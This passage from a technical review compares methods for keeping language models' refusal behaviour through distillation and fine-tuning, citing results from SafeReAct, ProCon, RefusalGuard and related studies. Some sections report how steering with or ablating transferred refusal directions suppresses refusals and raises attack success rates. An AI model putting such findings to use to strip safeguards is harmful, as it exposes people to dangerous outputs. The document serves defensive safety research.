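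The learned proportions roughly followed relative depth, but MATCHA used a band of neighbouring source layers for each target layer. Using several source layers made the predictions more accurate. When the source was the shallower model, the true target state was nearest to the prediction 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.6 per cent when the researchers fixed the layers by relative depth. Restricting MATCHA to one source layer per target layer worsened results on every retrieval measure. Letting the proportions vary from prompt to prompt also helped, so even the best fixed pairing of layers is an approximation.

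Simple pairing may still work for distillation despite these results. MATCHA's advantage over relative depth was largest between model families, and most distillation of this kind uses a teacher and student from the same family. The seven models were also frozen, whereas a student can adapt during training to whatever pairing the developer imposes. But the student may then have to do in one layer what the teacher does over several, and Sudakov and colleagues did not train any students to test how much this hurts performance.

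### Whether refusal directions carry across models

A hidden-state loss can only work well if some reasonable W maps the student's refusal direction to the teacher's. The best evidence on models of different sizes comes from *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025). They paired layers of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and fitted a map A h + p, where h is a hidden state, A is a matrix and p is a fixed vector, by minimising the average distance between one model's mapped states and the other's actual states. They trained the map on a mixture of chat and general documents.

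They then computed a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, applied the map to it, and used the result to steer the other model away from refusing. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers to harmful requests were harmless. The mapped direction suppressed refusal about as well as the target model's own refusal direction, whether the map went from the small model to the large one or the reverse.

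The experiment used only 15 answers at each steering strength, and the researchers had first searched for layers where steering worked in both models. Their formula adds p to the mapped direction. A direction is the difference between two averages, so p should cancel. Because they added it anyway, part of what they added to the hidden states was not the refusal direction. They note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with maps of this form.

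A more general problem is that a flexible map can make even random directions resemble a refusal direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) showed this with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that differ in architecture, so their results concern design rather than size. Their main target was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. When they fitted an unrestricted linear map on harmful and harmless prompts and applied it to random directions, some of the mapped directions had a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction. A high cosine after mapping is therefore weak evidence that two models represent refusal in the same way. Bello and colleagues compared their mapped direction with the target's own, but not with a random direction put through the same map. However,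 they fitted the map on general text, which gave it much less opportunity to specialise in refusal.

Bosco and Srinivasan therefore repeated the test with a rotation. If the columns of X_s and X_t hold the two models' states for the same prompts, they chose the matrix R that minimises

‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The condition means R preserves lengths and angles. A linear classifier trained to detect harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 1.00 when this rotation was used to transfer it to Falcon-Mamba. As a control, the rotation was fitted on mismatched prompts, pairing each Llama state with Falcon-Mamba's state for a different prompt. The AUC fell to 0.33, below chance.

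The researchers' conclusion that the two models share one representation of refusal seems too strong. They reason that a rotation cannot create a direction, but some rotation will carry any given direction onto any other, and this one was fitted on prompts that differed systematically in harmfulness. Mismatching the prompts presumably also paired harmful ones with harmless ones, which would ruin the fit whether or not the models had anything deeper in common. A stricter control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt. The researchers also left out whole categories of prompts and found that the carried-over classifier did poorly on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own classifier (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.78 on the hardest category). But a rotation that merely mapped onto Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction would produce the same pattern.

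The intervention results are more useful for distillation. Removing the rotated Llama direction from Falcon-Mamba raised its attack success rate from 10.5 to 44.0 per cent. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5 per cent, and removing a random direction gave 9.0 per cent. So a map that can't stretch anything is enough to transfer a direction that controls refusal, at least into this model. In RWKV-6, another model without attention, the difference between removing the rotated direction and removing a random one was smaller, with attack success rates of 54.7 and 32.3 per cent.

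The rotation only worked after the researchers standardised the hidden states, rescaling each entry to have a similar spread. When they fitted it on raw states, the refusal direction carried over from Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and removing it barely affected refusal. With standardised states, the cosine similarity was 0.998. They attribute the difference to the raw fit being dominated by the entries that vary most, which left the refusal direction poorly aligned. A hidden-state loss on raw states minimises the same kind of squared distance, so it could have the same weakness.

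Sudakov and colleagues also used their maps to transfer refusal directions. Averaged over all pairs, MATCHA suppressed refusal better than the other alignment methods on three sets of harmful requests, but results varied widely between pairs. In one breakdown, MATCHA's attack success rate was about 2 per cent for one pair that included Gemma and 73 per cent for a pair of small Qwen and Llama models. An ordinary neural network with no explicit layer pairing did best on 15 of the 42 pairs, compared with nine for MATCHA. Yet the same kind of network was much worse than MATCHA at reproducing the target's hidden states in general. A map that reproduces hidden states well can evidently still transfer refusal poorly, and vice versa.

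### Why ordinary data barely rewards keeping refusal

Suppose, for example, that a student is distilled from a teacher whose hidden states have a total variance of 100, summed over all their entries. The teacher's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts are 2 units apart along the refusal direction. The student copies the teacher perfectly except that it erases this gap by moving both groups' averages to the overall average.

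Let π be the share of training prompts that are harmful. The overall average then lies 2(1 − π) from the harmful group and 2π from the harmless one, so erasing the gap adds a mean squared error of

π · [2(1 − π)]² + (1 − π) · (2π)² = 4π(1 − π)

If half the prompts are harmful, the added error is 1, or 1 per cent of the variance. If only 1 per cent are harmful, the added error is 0.0396, or about 0.04 per cent of the variance. The student could then match 99.96 per cent of the variance and still lose the whole gap. On a set like Dolly, the penalty for losing the gap is close to zero.

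Averaging over tokens can reduce it further. If the gap appears at only five of 500 tokens and the variance is similar at all 500, the 0.04 per cent becomes 0.0004 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and the real share will depend on the model and layer. With enough training and nothing else to fit, the student would eventually remove even the small error from losing the gap. In practice, a smaller student will probably never match everything. If it still fails to match 10 per cent of the variance, its other errors are about 250 times as large as the error from losing the gap, and most of the training signal goes toward reducing them.

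The student's hidden state, though narrower than the teacher's, is probably wide enough to hold the refusal direction. A linear map from 2,304 dimensions to 3,584 must leave 1,280 unmatched, and the loss is lowest when those are the ones along which the teacher's states vary least. If a total variance of 100 were spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, each would have about 0.028. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts contributes more than that along the refusal direction, even when only 1 per cent of prompts are harmful. However, plain matching on ordinary data penalises the student very little for losing that direction.

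The obvious remedy is to train on more harmful prompts or give the existing ones more weight. If 1 per cent of prompts are harmful, counting each of them 99 times has the same effect as a balanced set and brings the penalty back to 1 per cent. Training only on harmful prompts would be a mistake. With π = 1 the formula gives zero again, because a student that treated every prompt as harmful would fit the data perfectly, and such a student might refuse everything. The harmless prompts should include some that look dangerous, since a student is most likely to confuse those with harmful requests.

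Even on balanced data, 99 per cent of the variance is unrelated to the gap. Standardising the entries may help, as it did for the rotation. A developer could also add a separate penalty for errors along the refusal direction.

### Aligning a model with a safer copy of itself

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of a hidden-state loss for refusal in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, using a loss with a separate term for harmful prompts. They worked with reasoning models that answer many harmful requests, including versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on long written-out reasoning. Each model's teacher was a modified copy of itself rather than a larger model, so teacher and student had the same number of layers and the same width.

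The researchers suspected that reasoning training had masked the models' refusals without removing them. Adding safety reminders or examples to the prompt made the models safer but worse at maths. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 33 per cent to between 17 and 27 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, fell from 88 per cent to between 75 and 81 per cent.

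Next they tried removing the weights most involved in reasoning. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its usual input, then deleted those that scored in the top 40 per cent on reasoning problems but not in the top 30 per cent on safety data. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, whereas deleting a random 20 per cent of weights made little difference. A pruned model that has lost its reasoning ability is no use as a product, but it can still provide target states for harmful prompts.

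The method, SafeReAct, uses two losses. The first is the distance between the trained model's hidden states on a harmful prompt and those of the pruned copy on the same prompt, with a reminder at the end not to write anything harmful or misleading. The second is the distance between the trained model's hidden states on a reasoning problem and those of the original, unpruned model. Both are sums over every fifth layer, which in the 8-billion-parameter model means layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. At step t of T, the total is

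L = a · [(1 − t/2T) · L_align + (t/2T) · L_retain]

where a is a fixed weight, set to 10. All the weight is on safety at first, and by the end the two losses count equally. There is no output loss and no matrix W. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the reasoning problems from LIMO, a set of about 1,000 worked solutions. Training lasted only 300 steps and used LoRA.

The formula doesn't specify which tokens the loss compares. The reminder comes after the request, and hidden states can't depend on later tokens, so the reminder can't affect the hidden states of the request. It can affect the loss only if the loss includes later positions, such as the end of the template.

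SafeChain, one of the comparison methods, is a form of output-only distillation. It fine-tunes on about 50,000 safe answers written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, with some reasoning data added in this comparison. The first three results columns give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last two give accuracy on maths problems.

| Model and method | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | XSTest | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
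|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama 8B, original | 33 | 29 | 8 | 88 | 81 |
| R1 Llama 8B, SafeChain | 27 | 8 | 9 | 63 | 66 |
| R1 Llama 8B, SafeReAct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | 80 |
| R1 Qwen 7B, original | 45 | 29 | 27 | 92 | 83 |
| R1 Qwen 7B, SafeChain | 8 | 5 | 7 | 71 | 70 |
| R1 Qwen 7B, SafeReAct | 1 | 0 | 5 | 91 | 81 |
| OpenThinker 7B, original | 43 | 28 | 19 | 93 | 78 |
| OpenThinker 7B, SafeChain | 9 | 8 | 10 | 79 | 69 |
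| OpenThinker 7B, SafeReAct | 0 | 0 | 4 | 91 | 76 |
| R1 Qwen 14B, original | 23 | 21 | 8 | 94 | 85 |
| R1 Qwen 14B, SafeChain | 7 | 7 | 5 | 81 | 75 |
| R1 Qwen 14B, SafeReAct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 94 | 84 |

SafeReAct nearly eliminated harmful answers on the first two tests and lowered accuracy by at most two points. SafeChain was less safe in every case and lost between 13 and 25 points on GSM8K. The other comparison method, circuit breakers, also trains on hidden states, but it pushes them away from their original values on harmful prompts instead of towards a safe target. It worked well on the Llama model, reducing harmful answers on JailbreakBench to 2 per cent, but barely helped OpenThinker and made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly worse. Training on hidden states seems not to be enough without a good target.

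SafeReAct also worked beyond reasoning models. On JailbreakBench, the share of harmful answers from a medical version of Llama-3-8B fell from 66 to 6 per cent, while its score on medical exam questions fell from 77 to 74. For two models with 32 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 23 to 2 per cent and from 27 to 3 per cent.

These results are impressive, but the main safety tests were not fully independent of the method. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench to choose how much to prune, and they used AdvBench to build the safety data that protected some weights from pruning. They did not use XSTest for either purpose, and the improvement on it was smaller but still clear. The maths scores may also be slightly inflated. The researchers tried four values of a on two of the models, and a = 10 gave the best GSM8K accuracy for both. With a = 5, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen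 model scored 86 per cent instead of 91.

The test for over-refusal is weak because the researchers used phrase matching to identify refusals. By this measure, the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts stayed between 2 and 4 per cent.

The comparison with SafeChain doesn't isolate the effect of matching hidden states, because SafeChain also used a different teacher and different prompts. A cleaner test would train the same model on the pruned copy's written answers to the same harmful prompts. If that worked equally well, the gains would be due to the safer copy rather than the hidden-state loss.

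For distillation, the study is most relevant to a student that could refuse before training and now refuses less. The study took its target states from the same network with some weights removed, so they were probably easy to match, but a larger teacher's states might be harder.

### Effects on capability

SafeReAct's second loss kept reasoning largely intact, but it trained the model to match its own earlier hidden states. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) provides evidence on whether a hidden-state loss helps a smaller model recover a larger one's skills, although it studies robot control, not refusal. The researchers pruned two models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements, each containing a language model with 6.74 billion parameters. They removed attention heads and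 parts of the MLPs but kept all the layers and the full width of the hidden state, so they needed neither layer pairing nor W.

They retrained each pruned model in two ways. One used only a loss on the recorded correct actions. The other added to this loss λ times the mean squared error between the student's hidden states and the unpruned teacher's, at the positions where the model produces its actions. They increased λ gradually from zero so that the new term wouldn't dominate early training. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed. The unpruned teachers completed 93.2% (OpenVLA-OFT) and 67.2% (CogACT).

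| Parameters removed (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, actions only | OpenVLA-OFT, with hidden states | CogACT, actions only | CogACT, with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| 45 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| 63 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 61.6 | 71.9 |
| 72 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 68.6 |
| 81 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 36.6 | 56.2 |
| 89 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 31.9 | 45.8 |

With up to 45 per cent of the parameters removed, the hidden-state loss made no significant difference. It started to help both models at 63 per cent, and it helped CogACT much more. At the most extreme compression, it still helped CogACT but no longer helped OpenVLA-OFT. At 81 per cent, training CogACT on actions alone for three times as long didn't match the results with the hidden-state loss, so the loss did more than speed up training.

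The hidden-state loss also helped in unfamiliar conditions. With 72 per cent of its parameters removed, CogACT completed 60.7 per cent of altered tasks with the loss and 37.2 per cent without it. The teacher completed 66.6 per cent. A similar result for refusals would support the argument for copying a teacher's refusal mechanism, but these tasks were physical.

Going from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion removes about 60 per cent of them, close to the reduction at which the gains began. The comparison is loose, because a student like Llama-3.2-3B already works before distillation starts, whereas OpenVLA-OFT completed only 0.8 per cent of its tasks after losing 63 per cent of its parameters and had to recover nearly all of its performance.

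The study also gives little support for hidden-state matching over output-only distillation. In the main comparison, the models without the hidden-state loss learned from recorded actions alone, without a teacher. Kim and colleagues tested matching the teacher's actions at only one moderate level of compression, where every method scored between 88.4 and 90.0 per cent. At the heavier levels, where the hidden-state loss helped, some or all of the gain might have come from using a teacher rather than from matching its hidden states.

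## Matching only the refusal direction

A loss on whole hidden states mostly trains the student to match variation unrelated to refusal. A narrower loss could compare only the projection on the refusal direction, which is one number per prompt. Nobody seems to have published this loss for distilling a large model into a small one, so the version below combines existing components.

The closest published teacher-student method is *SafeGene* (2026), which trains a small adapter for a student that has lost its refusal behavior. Its loss combines cross-entropy on safe answers, KL divergence to an aligned teacher's outputs and, optionally, a term that aligns the two models' intermediate representations on harmful prompts without singling out the refusal direction.

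### The projection loss

Let r̂_T be the teacher's refusal direction and r̂_S the student's, each extracted from its own model at its own layer. For a prompt x, let h_T and h_S be the two hidden states at the last token of the chat template. Each model then gets a standardised score:

s_T(x) = (r̂_T · h_T − m_T) / σ_T

s_S(x) = (r̂_S · h_S − m_S) / σ_S

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a model's projections over a fixed calibration set of harmful and harmless prompts. The full loss is

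L = L_out + λ · mean (s_S(x) − s_T(x))²

The loss compares one number from each model per prompt, so it needs no matrix W to convert between the models' widths. The two models can use different tokenizers, as long as the developer compares only the last token of the prompt.

Standardising matters because the scale of the projections varies widely between models. Before distillation, the projection gap of Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student was about 18 times that of their Llama student. A teacher and student from one family may be closer than that, but there is no reason to expect equal scales. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing refusals that emotional wording provokes, similarly divides each projection by the standard deviation of the projections over ordinary requests, but within a single model.

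Suppose calibration gives the teacher a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and gives the student, before distillation, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Partway through distillation, four prompts produce these values:

| Prompt | Teacher's projection | s_T | Student's projection | s_S | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 34 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
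| Disguised harmful request | 26 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 0.64 |
| Harmless request that sounds dangerous | 16 | −0.4 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary harmless request | 8 | −1.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.04 |

The mean squared difference is 0.27, so with λ = 0.1 the new term adds 0.027 to the loss. In standardised units, the teacher's projection gap is 1.8 and the student's is 0.9, so the student has lost half the separation. It also gives the disguised request the same score as the harmless request that sounds dangerous. Comparing only the two gaps would reveal the lost separation but not the identical scores.

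Some evidence suggests that a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction roughly indicates how firmly a model refuses it. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) fine-tunes models to refuse fewer harmless requests, using target states that differ from the originals only along the refusal direction. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the size of a query's projection correlated at 0.63 with how much of the refusal vector had to be removed before the model would answer.

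The developer should calculate m_S and σ_S before distillation and then freeze them. If training recomputed σ_S, a student that pulled all its projections halfway towards their mean would also halve σ_S. Its scores would stay the same, so the loss would not penalize the kind of shrinkage that distillation caused in Gemma.

Freezing works less well for a base student. Its later layers have not yet learned to refuse, so its initial σ_S is a poor predictor of how large a projection they will need to produce a refusal.

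As with whole hidden states, the loss needs harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

### What the gradient does and doesn't protect

For one prompt, the gradient of the squared difference with respect to the student's hidden state is

(2 / σ_S) · (s_S − s_T) · r̂_S

The gradient is a scalar multiple of r̂_S, so it points along the refusal direction or directly against it. For the disguised request, it is (2/2) · (−0.2 − 0.6) · r̂_S = −0.8 r̂_S. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push this state towards refusal. If r̂_S is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier toy example, the gradient is (−0.48, −0.64). Moving the state at right angles to r̂_S, along (0.8, −0.6), leaves the loss unchanged. In Gemma-2 2B, the loss constrains only one of the 2,304 dimensions at the chosen layer and token.

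Matching only the refusal direction should reduce capability little, mainly because the student can still arrange nearly all of its hidden state to suit the task, whereas matching whole hidden states constrains every dimension that W can reach. Arditi and colleagues' ablations also suggest that most skills depend little on the refusal direction.

However, training changes weights that every prompt shares. Suppose a matrix V produces the hidden state from an input vector a, so that h = V a. The gradient for V is the gradient for h multiplied by aᵀ. One training step on the disguised harmful request moves its state along r̂_S by an amount proportional to a · a, and moves the state of any other prompt, with input a′, by an amount proportional to a · a′. If a is (1, 2) and a maths problem has a′ = (2, 1), the two products are 5 and 4, so the maths problem's state moves four fifths as far towards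 refusal as the harmful request's.

Harmless prompts in the training data can counteract this, but only for prompts that resemble them. The protection is weaker still in earlier layers, because the gradient reaches them by passing back through the network, and a weight change there can alter later hidden states in any direction. The geometry gives a reason to expect small side effects, but only an experiment can show how large they are.

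### Which direction to use in the student

The teacher stays frozen, so the developer can extract its refusal direction once. For the student there are at least three options.

The simplest choice is the student's own direction, extracted before distillation. It suits a student that already refuses, because the student's later layers already respond to it. But training may move refusal elsewhere, and the loss would then protect a direction the student no longer uses. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) suggests that the original direction can still work after fine-tuning, though at a different layer. Fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the refusal direction appears, and the paper's default repair writes the original model's direction into the weights of the layer where the fine-tuned model's direction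 now appears. In a Llama-2-7b-chat model fine-tuned on medical data, this reduced the score for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, from 31 to 4. One of the other attack measures rose from 1.4 to 2.8.

The developer could also map the teacher's direction into the student, using the kind of map between widths described in the previous section. This is more useful for a base student, which has no refusals from which to extract a direction. But the mapped direction may have little or no effect on the student's later layers. The student could then match the teacher's scores exactly and still comply with every harmful request, unless the output loss also trained it to refuse.

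The third option is to re-estimate the student's direction during training. This would track the refusal mechanism if it moved, as it did in the Gemma student, but the direction could also keep rotating, because each new estimate would incorporate any change since the last one.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tried updating the refusal direction during fine-tuning and found it "very unstable". The updated direction often failed to meet their two conditions, that adding it makes the model refuse and that removing it stops the model from refusing. They instead used a direction computed in advance. Their method, DeepRefusal, ablates the refusal direction at random layers and tokens so that the model learns to refuse without it. This training probably disturbs the direction more than a loss meant to preserve it would.

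Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, re-estimated a refusal direction during training, and this worked well enough for their purposes. They updated it at fixed intervals by averaging over the prompts accumulated since the last update, while a loss pulled harmful prompts towards it. Re-estimation may therefore be feasible when the rest of the training supports the direction. For a student that already refuses, though, a fixed direction is easier to interpret because any change in the scores must come from the student's hidden states.

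The developer must also decide how many layers to constrain. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied damage from fine-tuning on small numbers of examples in four models. Ablating the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusals. A loss applied only at a middle layer could therefore fail to stop later layers from erasing the projection before it reached the output. The same study found that fine-tuning changed the models 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one, which suggests that such a loss would have damage to prevent.

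### Limiting drift during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested the closest relative of the projection loss. Their method, ProCon, records a model's projections before fine-tuning and penalises departures from them:

L = CE + α · mean over examples of Σ |z_t − z_0|

Here z_t is the projection of a hidden state on the original refusal direction at training step t, and z_0 is the projection of the same state before training. The sum runs over every layer and every token of the target answer. The reference is a copy of the same model, so nothing needs to be standardised. The penalty uses the absolute difference, so its gradient is the same size for small and large errors, whereas the gradient of a squared loss shrinks with the error.

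ProCon extracts the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt but applies the penalty to the tokens of the answer. The penalty may still protect refusal if the direction means roughly the same thing at both positions, but the experiments do not test this.

Du and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, with ten passes through the data. They re-extracted the refusal direction during training and found that it moved most in the first pass and that it drifted strongly in the layers close to the output in all three models.

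A light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training reduced the damage, while a strong one (1 or 2) reduced it further but lowered task accuracy. The researchers therefore tried a warm-up, with the strong penalty for the first few passes and no penalty for the next ten. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples, because ordinary training data lies almost entirely on the harmless side of the refusal direction. The table compares these versions with SWAT, a method that shifts more of the early learning onto parts of the network where changes do little harm to safety. ASR is the average percentage over two sets of harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and accuracy is the percentage correct on 500 reasoning problems.

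| Training | Llama-2 ASR | Llama-2 accuracy | Llama-3 ASR | Llama-3 accuracy | Qwen2 ASR | Qwen2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1 | 41.6 | 5.7 | 73.6 | 18.9 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| SWAT | 27.8 | 66.8 | 31.4 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 75.4 |
| ProCon, light penalty | 28.8 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 36.3 | 74.8 |
| ProCon, warm-up | 20.5 | 66.4 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
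| Safety examples alone | 35.3 | 66.8 | – | – | – | – |
| SWAT with safety examples | 24.8 | 67.2 | 11.0 | 76.8 | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| ProCon, light penalty, with safety examples | 17.0 | 66.8 | 12.5 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 75.8 |
| ProCon, warm-up, with safety examples | 12.9 | 67.0 | 9.2 | 76.2 | 17.6 | 76.0 |

The full method undid most of the damage in all three models and changed accuracy by no more than a point compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty alone was less reliable. In Llama-3, a light penalty reduced ASR by less than nine points, and SWAT did better than either version of ProCon until safety examples were added.

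The penalty's effect is clearest in Llama-2, where safety examples alone reduced ASR to 35.3 per cent and adding the penalty with a warm-up reduced it to 12.9 per cent. There is no equivalent comparison for the other two models. In Llama-3, SWAT with safety examples reached 11.0 per cent without any loss term on the refusal direction, so the examples may account for much of the reduction in that model.

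Two further runs on Llama-2 support the case for the penalty. When the researchers added 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests to the training data, ASR was 67.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4 with safety examples alone and 15.2 with the full method. When they trained on GSM8K, ASR was 51.4, 40.6 and 9.5 per cent respectively, and the full method's accuracy was 32.0 per cent, against 32.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

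Surprisingly, a penalty applied only at the start protects a model through ten further passes of unconstrained training. Du and colleagues attribute this to the training loss being highest at the start, where it produces the largest weight changes. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up changed little, lowering Llama-2's ASR by about three points and having mixed effects in the other models. The necessary warm-up ranged from about four passes for the Llama models to sixteen for Qwen2, and the safety examples roughly halved it. The extra training is unlikely to explain the gains, because the researchers report that extending ordinary fine-tuning by the same amount made safety worse.

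They also compared penalising every layer with penalising only the last. In Llama-2, the ASR was 28.8 per cent with every layer penalised and 48.3 per cent with only the last. Penalising every layer also gave the lower ASR in the other two models. But the loss is a sum over layers, so penalising all of them increases the total penalty at the same α, which could account for part of the difference.

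These results fit the idea that drift along the refusal direction causes some of the loss of safety, and the re-extracted directions stayed closer to the originals under ProCon. But any penalty on changes to hidden states might preserve some of the original behaviour. The experiments include no control with the same penalty along a random direction, which would have shown whether the refusal direction itself matters. They also don't measure over-refusal. ASR relies on phrase matching, but scores from a GPT-4o judge, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, show the same pattern. Llama-2's average was 1.20 before training, and rose to 3.33 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 1.44 with the full method.

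### Penalising changes to a refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, applied a similar penalty in a different kind of training. They froze all of a model's weights and trained small modules that edit its hidden states as it runs. If h is a hidden state before the edit and h̃ the same state afterwards, the loss is

L = L_task + λ · Σ mean ‖P (h̃ − h)‖²

The sum runs over the edited layers and the mean over prompts and edited tokens. P projects onto a small set of directions linked to refusal, which the researchers extract from the original model and keep fixed. With one direction, the penalty becomes (r̂ · (h̃ − h))², the squared change in the projection. A later section discusses whether refusal needs more than one direction.

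The penalty compares each state before and after that layer's edit. At later layers, the state before the edit already reflects earlier edits, so an early edit that avoids the refusal subspace at its own layer could still alter refusal in later layers without adding to the loss. ProCon avoids this problem because it compares every layer with the original model.

In the main test, each model trained on ten harmful examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The LoRA row shows ordinary fine-tuning, and RepBend trains a model to separate safe from unsafe states. "Severe" is the share of answers rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. All figures are percentages.

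| Method | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench severe | DirectHarm4 ASR | DirectHarm4 severe | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.0 | 28.0 | 10.5 | 26.5 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 33.0 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard almost completely prevented the damage as measured by ASR, which was below 1 per cent, but 21 per cent of the answers were rated severely harmful. These results are hard to reconcile, so either the ASR measure missed many harmful answers or the harmfulness ratings were too high. By the ratings, RefusalGuard was still much safer than LoRA, but it did slightly worse than both other defences on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B shows the same mismatch, with an ASR of 2.9 per cent on DirectHarm4 and 35.5 per cent of answers rated severe.

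The GSM8K scores are also puzzling. Ten harmful examples shouldn't teach a model any maths, so LoRA's 76 per cent is very unlikely to come from learning that the penalty prevented. RefusalGuard's score may be lower because the edits damaged existing skills. The utility results don't include the original models, whose scores would have shown whether this happened. The researchers describe the difference as a controlled tradeoff.

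Fine-tuning on harmless data is closer to ordinary distillation, and RefusalGuard reduced task accuracy less in that setting. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on GSM8K, medical questions and general instructions. ASR on AdvBench was between 35 and 37 per cent with LoRA and between 3.5 and 4.8 per cent with RefusalGuard, which scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower on the trained task. The rate of severe answers fell by less, from 42–44 to 24–26 per cent. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, lost more accuracy on GSM8K, scoring 74.3 per cent instead of 78.0.

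Comparisons with LoRA mix two differences, the penalty and the use of edits instead of weight changes. A test that varied only λ in Llama-3.1-8B isolates the penalty:

| λ | ASR (%) | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.772 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.749 |

The ASR before training was 7 per cent, so the strongest penalty kept the model as safe as it had been, but it lowered utility by 3.2 points. Setting λ = 0.1 gave most of the benefit and lowered utility by only 0.9 points. These results are the most direct evidence that protecting the refusal subspace preserves refusal. They also show that the protection reduces utility, even though it leaves every other direction unconstrained. Like ProCon, RefusalGuard has no reported test of over-refusal.

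### Shaping the teacher's refusal direction instead

Ham and colleagues used the refusal direction to train the teacher and then distilled through outputs alone. They considered a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. Developers normally train a base model to refuse before fine-tuning it for the customer. Ham and colleagues instead trained a separate teacher, Ref-Teacher, and used it to guide the base model's fine-tuning.

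The teacher learned from 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. Its loss is

L = CE + λ · mean (|1 + cos(f_harmless, R)| + |1 − cos(f_harmful, R)|)

where f is a prompt's hidden state at one layer and R is the current refusal direction. The second term pushes harmful prompts towards a cosine of 1 with R and harmless ones towards −1. The student then trained on the customer's data with cross-entropy and on the teacher's safety prompts with the KL loss, using soft targets at a raised temperature. The teacher also filtered the customer's data by removing any prompt whose hidden state had too high a cosine with R. The student's loss has no term for its own hidden states.

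The main tests used Llama-3-8B, with 1,000 customer examples drawn mostly from GSM8K. The student gave harmful answers to 0.9 per cent of test prompts and scored 47.0 per cent on the customer's task, averaged over four datasets in which 0 to 50 per cent of the examples were harmful. The conventional approach, which uses a separate filter to remove harmful examples, resulted in 1.7 per cent harmful answers and a task score of 41.3 per cent. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B trained with Ref-Teacher also gave harmful answers about 1 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the customer's data was harmful.

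The researchers then removed the soft-target distillation and the filter in turn:

| Distillation | Filter | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0 | 47.9 |
| Yes | No | 2.2 | 46.2 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 | 46.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 49.0 |

Without distillation, the student trained directly on the refusals, so even the first row includes safety training. Almost all the improvement in safety came from the filter. Distillation made little difference to safety and raised accuracy only when the filter was on. The comparison doesn't include a teacher trained without the cosine term in its loss, so it can't show whether shaping the refusal direction improved the teacher's soft targets.

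The direction made a good filter, but it was less accurate on some harmless data. It let through 97.7 per cent of harmless GSM8K problems but only 77.0 per cent of the general instructions in AlpacaEval. Discarding the other 23 per cent wastes data, and a student that copied the same separation into its hidden states might refuse some of those instructions.

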